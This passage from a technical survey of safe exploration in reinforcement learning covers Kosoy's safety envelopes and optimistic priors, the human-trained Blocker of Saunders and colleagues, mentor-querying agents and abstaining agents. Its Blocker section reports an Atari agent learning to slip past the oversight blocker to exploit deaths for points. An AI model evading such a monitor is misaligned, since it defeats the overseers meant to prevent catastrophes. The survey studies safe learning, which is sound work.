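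Suppose a robot has to get parcels to the other side of a frozen lake (this example isn't Kosoy's). Under one hypothesis the ice is thick, and crossing it is the fastest route. Under the other the ice is thin, crossing is fatal and the robot should go round. Drilling a test hole at the edge is safe under both. At first the robot may only drill or go round, and since it chooses between them at random, it soon drills. If the ice is thick, crossing becomes permitted. The robot might then reach an island where it can run further tests, and the set of permitted actions can grow again.

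Without the drill, the robot would go round forever. In the choice between a and b, the two sets share no action, so the agent has no permitted first move.

A designer would like to find this out before running the agent. Kosoy claims that checking whether a prior is learnable is, in general, NP-hard in the number of states and hypotheses, and that computing the Bayes-optimal policy is too. An efficient method for either would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. However, a program can efficiently check whether the safety envelope will expand far enough. Under any one hypothesis, the groups of states where the agent can settle don't overlap, so there are never more groups than states, and the program can examine each one.

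If the check fails, the designer could drop hypotheses until the remaining ones pass. Kosoy leaves open whether the most probable collection that passes can be found efficiently. As with the earlier cut-offs, the designer might drop the true hypothesis.

### Worlds that give warning

The robot's world happened to contain a safe test. Kosoy has also tried to state, as a condition on the environment, that such tests are usually available. She imagines a sequence of learners, A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on, each more powerful than the one before. A₀ enters traps at a rate of at most ε₀ per round. It runs for T₀ rounds, where ε₀T₀ is far below 1, and then A₁ takes over with everything A₀ has learned. This knowledge keeps A₁'s trap rate below some small ε₁, and the same holds for each later learner.

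If ε₀ is one in a million and T₀ is 10,000 rounds, the first stage has a risk of 1 per cent. Without the knowledge from that stage, A₁ might have destroyed itself at once. In a long sequence, the risk per stage has to shrink, because a hundred stages at 1 per cent each leave only a 37 per cent chance of survival.

Kosoy offers some evidence that our world is like this. Billions of years of evolution haven't produced a gene that destroyed all life. Early experiments with electricity and chemicals did no such damage, although the experimenters arguably didn't know enough physics to rule it out beforehand. But anyone who can look back on this record lives in a world that survived, so the record would look much the same if the danger had been greater.

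Another researcher objected that our world probably doesn't satisfy the condition, because avoiding nuclear war takes constant thought and nobody can study deterrence by starting wars. Kosoy replied that people already know from earlier stages that nuclear war is a bad idea, which is the pattern she wants to describe. The researcher answered that an agent using Thompson sampling might give a 5 per cent probability to a hypothesis under which a nuclear war is beneficial. It would then have a 5 per cent chance of starting one each time it drew a new hypothesis, and the chance of war would be about 64 per cent after 20 draws. Kosoy thought the agent would presumably discard that hypothesis first, but didn't prove it.

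She also suggested a formula for an optimistic prior. It starts from an ordinary prior ξ₀ and multiplies the weight of each environment μ by a factor that depends on regret:

ξ(μ) ∝ ξ₀(μ) × exp(-β × regret in μ).

The regret is that of an agent that acts almost optimally under ξ, so ξ appears on both sides of the equation and one has to look for a self-consistent solution. Environments where a sensible agent would do badly lose weight, and the parameter β sets the strength of this optimism.

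The choice between a and b shows the problem with this. Suppose β is 5 and the two environments start with equal weights, and ignore the slight randomness in the agent's policy. One solution leaves both weights at 1/2. In another, the agent takes a, which gives a regret of 0 in the environment where b is fatal and 1 in the environment where a is fatal. Their weights then become 99.3 and 0.7 per cent, respectively, so the agent is almost sure that a is safe without having observed anything. A third solution makes it just as sure that b is safe.

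The objector called the formula a hack because it makes the agent expect good luck in general, not for specific reasons. One such reason is that the predictable effects of a local action mostly stay local. Another is that small things often behave like larger ones, so the agent can learn about the danger of a big accident from a small one. Kosoy found these principles reasonable, and conceded that it isn't clear whether her own condition goes beyond assuming that the prior is learnable.

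### Learning to recognise danger from a person

If the designer can't write down the dangers in advance, a person can point them out as they come up. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested this in three Atari games. A person watched every frame and replaced any catastrophic action with a safe one before the agent could take it. After about four and a half hours, the researchers trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions. The Blocker then replaced the person for the rest of the agent's training.

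The researchers chose which events counted as catastrophes. In Pong, the paddle mustn't go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent mustn't shoot its own barriers, and in Road Runner, it mustn't die on the first level. Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, there were none in Pong or Space Invaders, and the death rate in Road Runner fell fifty-fold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001. Even at the lower rate, if a single death were final, the agent would have only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 frames.

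The Blocker's hardest problem was that the agent learned to get around it. In Road Runner, a player who dies at the right moment can repeat the first level and score more points. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for the Coyote to kill it, and the Blocker failed to recognise the danger there. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

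Catastrophes continued in all three games when the agent was heavily penalized for each one but nobody blocked its actions. In Pong, the cause was forgetting. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between 10^(-9) and 0.3.

The overseer only had to see that a catastrophe was imminent and name an action that would avert it, which took no skill at the games. Kosoy's sane advisor has to do more, because it must sometimes take the best action. The overseer's job was easier, though, because Saunders and colleagues deliberately chose catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment. When an agent loses a point in Pong, the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier, and an overseer would need to understand the game well to catch it.

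The time this takes is the product of the time per observation, the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and the number of catastrophes needed to train the Blocker. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, for a total of about four and a half hours. A danger detector is harder to train when the agent is careful, because the agent produces examples of catastrophes more slowly. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the danger zone, it attempted a catastrophe only once in about 100,000 observations, and at that rate collecting the 120 examples would have taken 110 days.

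Later systems automate more of the overseer's job. *UniIntervene++* (2026), a method for training robots, uses a learned agent to decide when to intervene, what corrective action to take and when to return control. A person can still take over as a last resort.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

Plaut and colleagues design an agent whose central rule is to ask for help when it meets something new, which the Blocker doesn't do. The agent has no prior over environments, which can have infinitely many states and may contain traps. It never observes its rewards. All its feedback comes from a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current state whenever the agent asks.

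The agent can describe each state by n numbers and measure the distance between any two states. The central assumption, local generalization, is that the mentor's advice carries over to similar states. Suppose the mentor took some action in state s'. If the agent takes that action in state s instead of the one the mentor would take there, the probability of any outcome changes by at most L times the distance between s and s', where L is a constant. The agent doesn't need to know L.

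In each round the algorithm does the following:

1. A learner predicts what the mentor would do.
2. The agent checks whether it has a record of the mentor taking that action in a state within a distance ε.
3. If it has, the agent takes the action itself. Otherwise it asks the mentor and copies the answer.
4. It also asks at random in a small share of rounds, to keep training the learner.

A wrong prediction does little harm, because the agent acts on it only if the mentor chose the same action somewhere nearby. Each mistake changes the probability of any outcome by at most Lε, so the total change is at most Lε times the expected number of wrong predictions. For example, suppose n = 1 and the run lasts T = 10^8 rounds. With the recommended settings, ε is 0.0001 and the learner makes about 100 wrong predictions, ignoring constants and logarithms. If L is 1, the bound on the total change is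 0.01. Departing from the mentor's path can lose at most the reward from the whole run, so the bound on regret is about 1 per cent of T.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, for any n, both the total regret and the number of questions grow at most like

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

up to logarithms and constants. Both are sublinear, meaning that their share of the T rounds goes to zero. Regret here is the difference between the mentor's reward and the agent's when both start from the same state. An agent that enters a trap its mentor would have avoided therefore keeps losing for the rest of the run.

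The share shrinks very slowly when n is large, because the agent may need a separate answer in every region of the state space. If each cell is a tenth as wide as the whole space, a square divides into 100 cells and a ten-dimensional cube into 10 billion. The table shows how the bound grows, again without constants and logarithms.

| Dimension n | Bound as a share of 10^8 rounds | Rounds needed to reach 1 per cent |
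|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10^8 |
| 2 | 4.6% | 10^12 |
| 5 | 22% | 10^24 |
| 10 | 43% | 10^44 |
| 100 | 91% | 10^404 |

Plaut and colleagues point out that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same regret exponent in 2012 for environments where the agent can recover from every error. Traps therefore don't seem to be the reason the exponent is so large. Plaut and colleagues suggest that a set of recorded examples could save the agent from having to ask questions across the whole space.

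This agent's distance measure supplies much of the knowledge of danger that the prior supplied in Kosoy's designs. In the plant with a fatal valve in each of its 1,000 rooms, this agent can manage with few questions, as Kosoy's did, if its distance measure puts the rooms close together. It never turns the fatal valve on its own, because it has no record of the mentor turning that valve in a similar room. If the measure puts the rooms far apart, the agent has to ask in every room. If the measure puts two rooms close together but their fatal valves differ, the assumption is false, and the agent may turn a fatal valve without asking.

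Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry similar risks. But if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a good distance measure has to place the two far apart, although they look almost identical. They compare the assumption to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody knows how to build.

The agent also needs a class of policies that includes the mentor's and has limited complexity. One version of the learner gives equal starting weights to a finite set of policies that approximates this class, then reduces the weight of any policy that wrongly predicts the mentor's actions. These weights are much like a prior over what the mentor might do, instead of over what the environment might be. Like Cohen and Hutter's agent, this one only has to match its mentor.

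### Abstaining when there is nobody to ask

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing. In each round the agent sees a situation, again described by n numbers, and either abstains or commits. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0 and teaches the agent nothing. Committing runs an existing policy whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy works at the origin, which represents the most familiar situation, and its expected reward changes by at most L per unit of distance.

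Their first impossibility result concerns agents that commit in the first round regardless of what they see. If the average distance of situations from the origin is infinite, there is a reward function that gives every such agent infinite expected regret. Very distant situations are rare, but the possible loss in them is large enough to outweigh their rarity.

The second result shows that caution isn't always enough. Suppose every situation is at distance T, where T is also the number of rounds. Committing might give 1 everywhere, or it might give 1 - LT at that distance, and both are consistent with a good result at the origin. If the two cases are equally likely, with L = 1 and T = 1,000, committing once has an even chance of losing 999, and never committing has an even chance of missing out on a total of 1,000. The expected regret is about half the number of rounds or more whatever the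 agent does, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret here. This is close to the choice between a and b, with waiting as a third option.

Liaw and Plaut have an algorithm whose regret is sublinear when the situations come independently from a fixed distribution. It always abstains at distances greater than ln T from the origin. It divides the region within that distance into small boxes, and commits in each box until the rewards there show with high confidence that committing does harm. Over a million rounds ln T is about 14, so with L = 1 no trial has an expected loss much above 14. The algorithm roughly matches Kosoy's suggestion that agents should be optimistic about questions they can settle with small losses and pessimistic about those that would take large losses to settle.

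The regret is at most of order

(L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(distance ≥ ln T),

where σ measures the noise in the rewards. The second term is the reward the agent may miss by abstaining in distant situations. If the chance of exceeding a distance r falls like 1/r, this term is still about 7 per cent of T after a million rounds and 4 per cent after 10^12. The logarithms in the first term are costly too. Without the constants, that term drops below T only after about 10^20 rounds when n is 2.

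Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable for every T, because any single finite loss becomes negligible over a long enough run. The model has no traps that the agent can't leave, and the agent's actions don't affect which situations come next.

### What the designer has to supply

The choice between a and b shows how much each kind of information helps the agent. In the last row, the agent can also do nothing, and we assume that a and b are both far from anything familiar.

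| Design | What the designer supplies | What happens in the choice between a and b |
|---|---|---|
| Mitta and colleagues | Labels for nearby unsafe states, and initial counts for where actions lead | With equal counts, both actions have a risk of 1/2, and the agent picks one at random |
| Kosoy's safety envelope | A set of safe actions for each hypothesis | No action is in both sets, so the agent can't start |
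| Saunders and colleagues | A person who recognises catastrophic actions in time | The agent survives if the person knows which action is fatal |
| Plaut and colleagues | A mentor, a distance measure and a class of possible mentor policies | The agent asks and copies the mentor |
| Liaw and Plaut | A safe default, a policy that works in familiar situations, a distance measure, L and σ | The agent abstains for ever |

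Labels don't help in the first row because the agent already knows that the fatal state is bad. It needs to know which action leads there, and a prior with equal counts doesn't contain that information. The two designs that reliably get past the first move both rely on a person who knows which action leads to the fatal state.

A safe default doesn't require such a person, but it has to be available whenever the agent is unsure. A medical robot that hasn't started an operation can leave the patient alone. Halfway through the operation, stopping may be as dangerous as continuing, so a reward of 0 for doing nothing is no longer accurate.
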